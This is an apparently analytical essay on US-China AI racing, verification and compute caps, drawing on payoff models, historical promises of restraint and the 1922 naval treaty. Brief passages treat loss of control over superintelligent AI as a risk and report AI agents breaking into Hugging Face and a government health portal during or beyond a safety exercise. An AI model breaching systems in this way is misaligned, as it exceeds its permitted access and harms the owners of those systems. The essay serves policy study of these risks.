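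A leader might put off slowing down even as its lead grows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that several people in Washington wanted a larger lead over China before slowing American development, but nobody could say how large. Qian attributes this wish more to anxiety than to the size of the gap, because Chinese models had consistently trailed American ones over the previous year.

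### If winning could also destroy the winner

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the assumptions of racing advocates should also expect racing to be extremely dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman adopt both without defending them. Their argument challenges pessimists about agreement, who usually treat decisive advantage as safe for whoever gains it.

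Pursuing a decisive advantage through AI is dangerous. A rival might attack the project before it succeeds, or the developers might lose control of an AI that can defeat any army. Gaining such an advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop reliable methods of control. Even if the AI obeyed its operators, it could give a small group enough power to overthrow their country's government. That should worry American voters, though it may not worry the people who would be in the group.

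Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, the paper's table reverses these last two figures, but the argument works only in this order.) With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than one-ninth likely to do the same, and even poor verification could provide that much confidence.

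The result depends on the low value of racing while the rival holds back. If that value were 9, a state would have to be more than 50 percent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back itself. If it were more than 10, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival was holding back, which is the prisoner's dilemma that pessimists have in mind. Katzke and Futerman show how the danger of losing control could make agreement possible, but they don't estimate the probability of losing control, so they don't show that the danger is great enough.

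In one of their own examples, the United States races to build superintelligence. It believes there is a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese control no better than human extinction, so it takes the 10 percent risk. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, the United States would choose not to build.

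Katzke and Futerman agree with the pessimists that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake, and they rely on verification instead. They think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI by its need for the very largest data centres, though they concede that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. A more immediate problem is that companies also use their largest data centres to train commercial models.

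### When a growing danger stops the race

Formal models give some support to the idea that shared danger can make cooperation possible. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single round between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that upset the balance of power, repeated rounds and the possibility of striking first. Each addition makes the competition worse, even repeated rounds, which usually help rivals cooperate.

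Root finds a possible way out only after adding risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse of AI, its spread to others, or AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Such cooperation may be narrower than an agreement to stop racing, since two rivals could keep AI from everyone else while still competing with each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

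Suppose two states are competing over a stake worth 10. If both hold back, they share it and get 5 each. If only one races, it takes the whole stake. If both race, each has an even chance of taking it all. But any race, even by one state, might end in a catastrophe that leaves both with −10.

| Chance of catastrophe | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
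|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 | 5 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| 10% | 8 | 5 | 3.5 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| 30% | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | About 78% |
| 40% | 2 | 5 | −1 | 50% |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | About 33% |

When the danger is below 25 percent, each state wants to race whatever the other does. Above that, each prefers to hold back if it is sure enough that its rival will too. The confidence it needs falls as the danger grows, so verification that was inadequate at 30 percent could be good enough at 50 percent.

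Each state keeps to the agreement because decisive advantage is no longer worth the danger of racing for it, not because its promises have become more reliable. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race. When the danger is 40 percent, joining the race is worth −1 to it, while standing aside is worth −4.

Whether an agreement lasts also depends on when the danger comes. If every year of racing carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, a six-year race would carry a risk of about 26 percent, just enough to make restraint attractive. After three years of racing without a catastrophe, the remaining risk would be only about 14 percent, and both states would want to finish the race. An agreement would be more likely to last if most of the danger came at the end, as it would if automated AI research were the riskiest stage.

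### Will governments believe in the danger?

These calculations depend on how much danger leaders perceive, which may be very little. If one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent and the other at 10 percent, the less worried government will race. The other will expect this and race too.

Safety research can undermine restraint for the same reason. If engineers cut the perceived danger from 40 to 10 percent, they make the race safer but also remove the state's reason to hold back. If their method works less well than they think, the state will have resumed a race it should still have avoided. A government may also trust its own engineers more than its rival's and conclude that the safest course is to finish first.

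A shared danger gives a state more reason to reach an agreement with its rival, but also more reason to attack the rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a country's allies would have reason to fear its automated research, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Governments might sabotage it if they saw no quick way to negotiate a halt. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

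President Trump's statements suggest some awareness of the danger, but not enough to make restraint his priority. In November 2026, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same speech, he opposed international regulation that would "control or stifle" it. Public remarks are only rough evidence of what a government believes, but these suggest that Trump doesn't think winning the race would probably be a disaster.

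### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China about the risks and benefits of AI. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. China's foreign ministry described much the same agreement but used the term "AI".

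The channel had a practical purpose. VOA reports that nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If agents like these broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington might struggle to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on this problem.

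Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped for more from the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The meeting produced few public results. A day later, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping would create "joint guardrails", a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he didn't say what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s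 best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". This was the most specific result reported from the talks, but VOA reported that no written statement from them included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described Xi speaking more generally about keeping AI under human control. The governments would still have to decide which military actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

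Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship allows. In remarks reported by VOA, he said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. China has little reason to freeze a gap it hopes to close, and the United States doesn't want to give up its lead. But the hope of catching up also gives China less reason to attack, and it leaves the outcome uncertain enough that insurance appeals to both sides. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to hold talks, but considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

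### Why incident talks are an easier problem

The incident channel mainly addresses an information problem. After an accidental cyberattack, both governments would want the victim to know that it was an accident. A government might still lie about a deliberate attack or hide an embarrassing failure, but it wouldn't give up any AI capability by telling the truth. A state that pulled far ahead would gain little by abandoning the channel, so its continued use of the channel would be weak evidence that it would keep a promise that limited its power.

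The understanding about military AI could become a harder test. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their adversaries. If letting AI act alone won battles, each side would be tempted to remove people from wartime decisions. For now, Bessent says the understanding has "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the same interview, he insisted American laboratories must keep their lead.

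An agreement between the two governments would test the commitment problem only if the leading state would later have a strong reason to break it, as with a limit on training more powerful models. The "joint guardrails" might eventually include such a limit. Until they do, the talks are weak evidence for either side of the argument, since neither government is known to have offered to give up an advantage.

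The incident channel could still help with a later agreement. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. Those staff and reporting rules could later help verify a limit on AI development, if the governments agreed to one.

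## Did past rising powers keep their promises of restraint?

The United States and China have not yet made each other a promise about AI that either would gain much by breaking. Earlier great powers did make such promises, or at least encouraged rivals to expect restraint, and some later became strong enough to break them at little risk.

| Case | What the stronger side promised | What made it believable | Did power shift as expected? | Did the promise hold? |
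|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from about 1900 | Equal access to a Central American canal, but no general restraint | Few quarrels left once Britain gave way | Yes, over decades | Yes, after one lapse |
| Germany, from 1871 | No more territorial demands in Europe | Bismarck's treaties and conduct | Yes, over decades | Until he lost office |
| United States, from 1945 | To defend its allies and follow shared economic rules | Troops abroad and joint institutions | It began at its peak, and its allies recovered | Mostly |
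| United Germany, 1990 | Smaller forces, fixed borders, no nuclear weapons | A treaty, NATO and European integration | Slowly | Yes, so far |
| United States, 1990 | Disputed oral assurances about NATO | Very little | Much further than expected | No, if it was a promise |
| China, from 2003 | A "peaceful rise" | Dependence on foreign trade | Yes, quickly | Partly |

### Britain's bet on the United States

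By the 1890s, American industry had overtaken Britain's. Britain accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border after the United States hinted at war. It also gave up its treaty right to a share in any canal across Central America, and it withdrew its last garrisons from Canada in 1905 and 1906.

Britain got few promises in return. One, in a 1901 treaty, was that ships of all nations could use the Panama Canal on equal terms. In 1912, Congress exempted American ships from the tolls when they sailed between American ports. Britain protested, and President Wilson persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption in 1914, before the canal opened. Canada was a better test of American restraint, because the tolls were a small matter. The United States could have seized Canada at almost any time after the British garrisons left, but it never tried.

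*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains why the United States' earlier behaviour was a poor guide to how it would act later. Its disputes with Britain in the Americas mattered far more to Washington than to London. Once the United States had won them, the remaining questions were broader ones on which the two countries largely agreed. Yoder's 2013 dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, treats a withdrawal like Britain's as a test of the other state's intentions, because a hostile state is more likely to reveal its hostility when nothing holds it back. The dissertation also finds that leaders in such cases mostly didn't realise they were learning about intentions this way.

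Britain stayed safe from American attack but could no longer act independently, much like Fearon's declining state. When Britain invaded Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States withheld financial help until Britain agreed to leave, and no promise made around 1900 covered that kind of financial pressure.

### Germany with and without Bismarck

After defeating France in 1871, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck told other governments that Germany was "saturated" and wanted no more land in Europe. He backed this with treaties, including a secret one in 1887 in which Germany and Russia each agreed to stay neutral in most wars involving the other. But his restraint had limits. In 1875, German newspapers and officials talked of a preventive war against France until Britain and Russia objected.

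Emperor Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in 1890 and let the Russian treaty lapse within months. From 1898, Germany built a battle fleet to challenge Britain's. A British or Russian official who trusted Bismarck's word in 1880 would have judged him correctly but failed to predict what Germany did after he left, because the policy of restraint depended on him and the parliament had little control over foreign affairs.

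Hitler's assurances were lies, but for a time they were hard to disprove. As Yoder notes, Nazi Germany claimed it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. This was consistent with the annexation of Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938, but not with the occupation of Prague in March 1939. By then Germany had also gained the Czech arms industry.

The treaty that allowed Germany to reunite in 1990 limited its armed forces to 370,000 people. Germany also renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and accepted its border with Poland. It has kept these terms, and its current plans to expand its forces would still leave them well below the limit. A new chancellor could not easily have reversed course as Wilhelm II did, because Germany planned its defence through NATO, had allied troops on its soil and soon shared a currency with its neighbours. The treaty hasn't faced a hard test, though, because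 few German voters wanted a larger army until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Binding the strongest state

The political scientist John Ikenberry has the best-known theory of how a dominant state can make its restraint last. In *After Victory*, he argues that the order a victor builds after a major war depends on states' ability to make commitments and restrain power. The victor joins institutions whose rules and joint decisions limit how it can use its strength. Weaker states then have less reason to fear it, so they accept its leadership instead of resisting. Leaving the institutions is slow and difficult, so the limits should outlast the conditions that produced them.

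Ikenberry's book compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. According to a review of the book (Roland 2003), Britain restrained its own power in 1815 in return for the other great powers' commitment to regular conferences. In 1919, France gave up a lasting advantage by dropping its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany, partly because Britain and the United States promised to defend it against a German attack. The US Senate never approved President Wilson's guarantee, and the British one lapsed with it.

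After 1945, the United States joined a permanent alliance, kept troops in Europe and helped to set up the institutions that still govern much of world trade and finance. Many scholars expected US alliances to weaken once the Soviet threat had gone, but the alliances did not weaken in the 1990s. Ikenberry's *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* credits the "binding" effect of the institutions, and this period provides the best evidence for his theory.

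*Pushing Restraint*, a sceptical review in The National Interest, grants that the postwar settlements used institutions to limit power, then asks, "But does it say very much?" The objection is fair, because the United States also gained influence from its alliances and may have kept them for that reason. A harder test is whether an institution stopped the United States from doing something it wanted to do. In 1971, President Nixon ended the American promise to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold, without consulting his allies, because keeping it had become too expensive. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member. The institutions made restraint less burdensome for the United States and betrayal more damaging, but the country could still leave them.

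America's allies also had less to fear than a declining state usually does. The United States was near the peak of its relative power in 1945, and Western Europe and Japan were about to recover. Yoder points out that other states worry less about the future intentions of a state whose advantage is shrinking.

### What Washington told Moscow in 1990

In February 1990, Secretary of State James Baker told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" east if a united Germany belonged to it. *Deal or No Deal* (Shifrinson 2016) argues that American officials informally pledged not to expand the alliance. In *Correspondence* (Maass and Shifrinson 2017), Richard Maass accepts that there is substantial evidence of such an offer and that the offer helped persuade Gorbachev, but he disputes the causal and moral conclusions Shifrinson draws from it. The historian Mark Kramer,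 who debated Shifrinson in a separate *Correspondence* (Kramer and Shifrinson 2017), has long maintained that the talks concerned only East German territory.

The 1990 treaty did put one geographical limit in writing, barring foreign troops and nuclear weapons from eastern Germany. That limit has largely held, although Russia complained in 2024 about a naval headquarters in Rostock. The treaty set no such limit for Poland or Hungary, which still belonged to the Soviet alliance. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its former allies sought NATO's protection from Russia, and the first three joined in 1999.

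The written limit on foreign bases in eastern Germany survived, while the oral assurance about NATO expansion from the same negotiations did not. Writing probably helped, but the written limit was also easier to keep, because nobody badly needed foreign bases there, whereas Poland badly wanted to join NATO. Whatever Baker meant, Gorbachev made concessions that Moscow could not take back, and soon afterwards Moscow had lost most of its power to hold Washington to any commitment.

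### What a rising state's cooperation reveals

The Communist Party adviser Zheng Bijian popularised the phrase "peaceful rise" in 2003 to assure other countries that China would grow without seeking to dominate them. China's economy later reached nine times its 2001 size, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, and China has not fought a major war during its rise. It has a worse record on specific promises. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, it promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy for fifty years after 1997, but in 2020 it imposed a security law that Britain called a clear breach of the treaty. Xi Jinping said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, but it has since installed missiles there. China rejects the criticism in both cases.

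American officials could have learned little about China's intentions from its good behaviour in the early 2000s. Yoder argues that a weak but rising state has reason to cooperate whether its aims are friendly or hostile, because cooperation keeps others from trying to stop its growth. Suppose a rising state is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and that friendly states always cooperate while hostile ones cooperate 90 percent of the time. Seeing the state cooperate then raises the chance that it is friendly from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

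Bad behaviour can be ambiguous too. China's claims in the South China Sea might reflect a desire for natural resources, regional military power or control of shipping, or a sense of national identity. Washington cares much more about some of these than others, so if China's aims were threatening, it would have reason to claim a harmless one.

*Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) offers a partial remedy. If the declining state mildly opposes its rival whatever the rival does, a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly and is more likely to reveal itself. In the example, if this cut the share of hostile states that cooperate from 90 to 30 percent, a state that cooperated would have about a 77 percent chance of being friendly. Yoder's model suggests that the declining state could then learn enough to avoid preventive war even when a large shift in power is coming. However, the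 policy creates some needless friction with states that were friendly all along. It also solves only an information problem, so it would not help Fearon's two states, which already know that their interests conflict.

### Why declining states often wait

Britain in 1900 and the United States in 2001 both helped a possible rival grow. Edelstein finds in *Over the Horizon* that this is more common than most theories predict. Leaders tend to put off dealing with distant threats while they profit from cooperation, and they dislike drastic action when the future is unclear. Edelstein also notes that their countries may regret it later.

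The bargaining model gives the same result if leaders are impatient. If the declining state in the basic example valued a payoff next period at 70 percent of the same payoff today, instead of 90 percent, fighting would be worth about 0.67 to it. Taking the whole stake today would be worth 1, even if it got nothing afterwards, so it would choose peace, and its later leaders would bear the loss.

A review for the Modern War Institute, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, finds the argument convincing but criticizes Edelstein for not explaining how to measure a leader's time horizon. Without a measure, it is too easy to label any leader who waited as short-sighted.

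Declining states can also cut their commitments. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), MacDonald and Parent examined eighteen cases of sharp relative decline among great powers since 1870. They found that such states frequently retrench, often effectively, and that the speed of decline helps explain how far they retrench and in what form.

In *Decline or Renewal?*, a review of their later book, Zelikow (2019) agrees with the argument but not with how they chose their cases. They define decline by a country's share of economic output, which excludes Germany before 1914 even though its leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia had retrenched successfully after its defeat by Japan in 1905, and Zelikow thinks this success made its leaders bolder in the crisis of July 1914. A state that sincerely promises restraint while it is weak may change its mind after it recovers.

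### A monopoly without a preventive war

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew the Soviet Union was trying to build them. Some prominent people wanted to act before it succeeded. Perkins concludes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that the philosopher publicly supported a form of preventive war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes airpower theorists who thought strategic bombing would work best if the United States attacked first.

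The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In 1949, a military committee estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but not force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. In 1950, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* said that American forces could strike a powerful blow and open the way to victory in a long war, but that this was not enough to advance the American position in the Cold War. Washington also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In 1946, it proposed international control of atomic energy, which Moscow rejected.

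Public talk of preventive war was loudest after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested that the country consider a "war of aggression for peace", and the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson for saying he was ready to bomb the Soviet Union. Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and Time's *Background For War* reported that he had muffled official discussion of it.

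This counts somewhat against Burdette and Demelash's finding that states are most likely to attack to preserve a monopoly. American leaders had a nuclear monopoly, expected to lose it and still held back. Moral objections were part of the reason, and a democracy's leaders may have them again. But Truman never had the option of a quick, easy victory, so his restraint is weak evidence of what a president would do with that option. The United States couldn't even dictate terms during its monopoly, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

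### How often states keep their word

Large studies of treaties mostly cover alliances, which are promises to friends. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states honoured their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time between 1816 and 1944. Major powers and non-democracies broke them more often, and changes in power strongly predicted broken promises.

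*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) covers 304 two-country alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 105 ended because a member violated the terms. When either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10 percent since the signing, the risk that the alliance would end early was 88 percent higher. Agreements that also covered non-military matters, such as trade, had a 62 percent lower risk of ending in violation, though Leeds and Savun can't rule out that friendlier states sign broader agreements. Alliances that required peacetime military coordination had a higher risk of ending in violation, perhaps because ambitious plans cause quarrels.

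These figures probably overstate how much a rival could rely on a promise. States rarely sign alliances they expect to break, and Leeds and Savun left out treaties in which states promised only not to attack each other, which are closer to what a declining state needs.

The famous cases have a similar bias, because if a declining state attacks, nobody finds out whether its rival would have kept a promise. For example, Russia never got the chance to show whether it would have restrained itself in the Balkans after 1917, when its military build-up was due to finish. Promises were mostly tested when the declining state already thought the risk was tolerable. This could make rising states look more trustworthy than they are, though some of the states that were attacked might also have kept their word.

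Sceptics offer a simpler explanation, that restraint lasts as long as it serves the stronger side. The American Interest (2018) argues that a country whose position keeps improving has little reason to risk everything in an early showdown when it could wait for a better balance. The sceptical view fits Germany under Bismarck, China before about 2010 and the United States in 1971. It fits Wilson's repeal of the canal tolls less well, because he gave up a small advantage to a weaker claimant that had no practical way to force him. If anything a state does counts as serving some interest, the sceptical view can explain any outcome. Ikenberry's theory is compatible with states following their interests, but it adds that institutions can change those interests. Germany since 1990 is the clearest example.

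### What an AI shift would lack

The promises of restraint that lasted had outside support, which a promise by the United States or China would probably lack if either took the lead in AI. Germany's neighbours could rely partly on the American, British and French troops stationed there, and Soviet troops stayed in eastern Germany until 1994, while the new arrangements took hold. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other place a comparable check inside its AI projects.

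The institutions that constrained the United States and Germany linked allies that were mostly democracies and had a common enemy for much of the time. The United States and China trade heavily and both belong to the World Trade Organization, but each treats dependence on the other as a danger. If Leeds and Savun's result applies to rivals, linking an AI agreement to trade might still make the agreement harder to break, though a state with a decisive advantage would have little need for the trade.

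Time to test a rising power's promises may be the hardest thing to replace. Britain gave way to the United States over about a decade, one dispute at a time, and could have changed course if Washington had used each concession to demand something worse. Congress had two years to correct its mistake over the canal tolls. If AI shifted power within months, a rival would have to trust the leader's largest promise before seeing it keep any small ones. Leaders would also lose the reason for waiting that Edelstein describes, because the threat would arrive while they were still in office.

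## Can caps, ratios or freezes prevent the shift?

A limit on AI development is meant to prevent the shift in power, so that neither state has to rely on a promise that the other will be generous after it. In the basic example, if the odds of winning a war stayed even, the state that would otherwise decline could accept an ordinary division of the stake in every period. The other state would still have to promise not to grow stronger, but its rival could check this from the start and respond to a breach while it was still strong enough.

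Caps, ratios and freezes affect the balance of power differently. Suppose one state has 100 units of compute and its rival has 40. A cap sets the same ceiling for both. A cap of 100 lets the rival catch up, while a cap of 50 forces the leader to give up half its compute. A ratio of 5 to 2 lets both keep growing but fixes their relative strength. A freeze holds them at 100 and 40.

If each state's chance of winning a war equaled its share of compute, the leader's chance would stay at 71 percent under the ratio or the halt, but would fall to 50 percent under the cap once the rival caught up. A cap meant to prevent one shift in power can therefore cause another, and the leader will consider this before signing.

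### The naval treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building expensive new battleships. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries scrap 66 finished and unfinished capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), 30 of them American.

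The treaty that these countries signed with France and Italy in February 1922 came close to his plan. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. This gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty also capped new capital ships at 35,000 tons each and, with a few exceptions, halted their construction for ten years. In 1924, the US Navy used the battleship Washington, which was about three-quarters finished, as a target and sank it.

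The navies soon began competing in ships that the Washington treaty restricted less. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built many of the largest size allowed. A conference in Geneva failed to limit their number in 1927, largely because Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted to match Britain with fewer, larger ones. The London treaty of 1930 set limits on American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Washington treaty had also let the United States and Japan each turn two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Japan's two, Akagi and Kaga, launched planes against Pearl Harbor in 1941.

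By the mid-1930s, Japan wanted to replace the ratio with a common upper limit that would let it build as many ships as the United States. The Americans and British refused. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended in December 1936. Less than a year later, Japan began building Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons that its navy had been secretly designing since 1934.

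The Washington Naval Treaty stopped most battleship construction by its members for over a decade, although it is hard to say how large a race it prevented, because the US Congress was already reluctant to pay for the American ships. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch, so a country that left the treaty couldn't overturn the naval balance before the others responded. An AI agreement would probably lack this advantage.

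### Fixing a ratio between unequal rivals

Japan's share was the hardest to settle in 1922. Its naval planners believed an attacking fleet had to be one and a half times as strong as the defender. With 70 percent of the American tonnage, Japan would face a fleet 1.43 times as strong as its own and could expect to defend itself. With 60 percent, it would face a fleet 1.67 times as strong. American planners who used the same rule would have wanted 60 percent for the same reason Japan wanted 70, so no ratio could have made both sides confident.

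Japan accepted 60 percent partly because Katō Tomosaburō, the admiral who led its delegation, thought an unlimited race against American industry would leave it even further behind. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's cables and knew Japan would settle for that ratio if pressed. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands, which made it harder for their fleets to fight near Japan.

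Katō's reasoning also applies to AI. A state will accept a smaller share than its rival's only if it expects to do worse in a race. Suppose the United States and China would each lose the equivalent of 10 percent of their combined AI power by racing, and both expect the race to leave the United States with 80 percent. The United States would then accept anything above 70 percent and China anything above 10, so any US share between 70 and 90 percent would satisfy both. If China instead expected the race to end level, it would insist on at least 40 percent, and no ratio would satisfy both because the United States would still want more than 70.

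*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that this gap may heavily affect what each side would accept. The two governments would also have to agree on what to count, as the naval negotiators did when they defined a standard way of measuring a ship's tonnage. A similar unit for AI is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. But two countries with the same computing capacity could still differ greatly in their algorithms and in how well their armed forces used AI.

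### A draft agreement with a compute cap

The most detailed proposals for AI start from a common cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a fuller version for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They worry mainly that superintelligence would cause human extinction, so they want limits that could last for decades if necessary.

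Their draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² operations but below these limits | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved techniques |
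| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Running a group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

The limit is lower for older models because developers could otherwise keep improving the powerful systems they already have. Developers already exceed the main limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the main limit. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement's technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

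The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto. Scher and colleagues think both countries are essential, because if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, another would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Why a fixed cap becomes looser

A cap on compute doesn't stop AI capability from growing, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow nine times as much effective compute after two years.

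| Years of progress | Effective training allowed by a fixed cap of 10²⁴ | Cap needed to hold capability still | Unmonitored H100s allowed if that limit falls at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | about 5 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | about 2 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | less than 1 |

After about 15 months, a permitted training run would match the one that produced DeepSeek-R1. Unmonitored chips would also become more useful. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years of progress, they could reach the same capability in a little over five months.

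Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to the same estimate. A ratio works better than a cap when both countries share the progress, because their relative strength stays the same. But if the weaker state in a 5:3 arrangement secretly made a discovery as large as the transformer, its 3 units of compute would do the work of 21.6.

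Better algorithms also make breakout faster. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train with today's methods, and a state could take control of 100,000 H100s on its own territory. With the chips running at half their peak speed, training would take almost eight months. After two years of algorithmic progress, it would take 26 days. Nobody knows how much training a decisive advantage would require, but training time would fall by the same proportion whatever the figure. An agreement that gave other states enough time to respond in its first year might no longer do so in its third.

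### Tightening the limits, and what it costs

Governments could lower the cap every year to offset better algorithms. In the draft, the head of the technical body can lower it immediately if delay would endanger security, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Either country could therefore block a tighter cap, and would have a reason to do so if its researchers were doing well under the old one. Negotiators could avoid this by making the cap fall automatically unless both countries agreed to keep it. Even then, the limit on unmonitored chips would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

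They therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a compute limit effective. They expect the ban to be fairly narrow, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Checking compliance would mean interviewing scientists and relying on whistleblowers, and governments might stretch the ban to block useful work or target critics.

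The growing use of AI in research would make such a ban harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to stop training before models could do much AI research themselves, because after that point governments would also have to control how people use existing models. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's ability to build its successors had been driving much faster progress since about that summer. If so, a ban that covers only new training may already be too narrow.

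Another option is to control the chips. The draft would have governments track down existing chips and gather larger groups of them in monitored facilities. This makes secret training harder but doesn't stop a government from expelling the inspectors and seizing the chips. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other states much more warning, because a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues rejected this because it would also deprive people of the AI they already use.

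### Chips that enforce a balance

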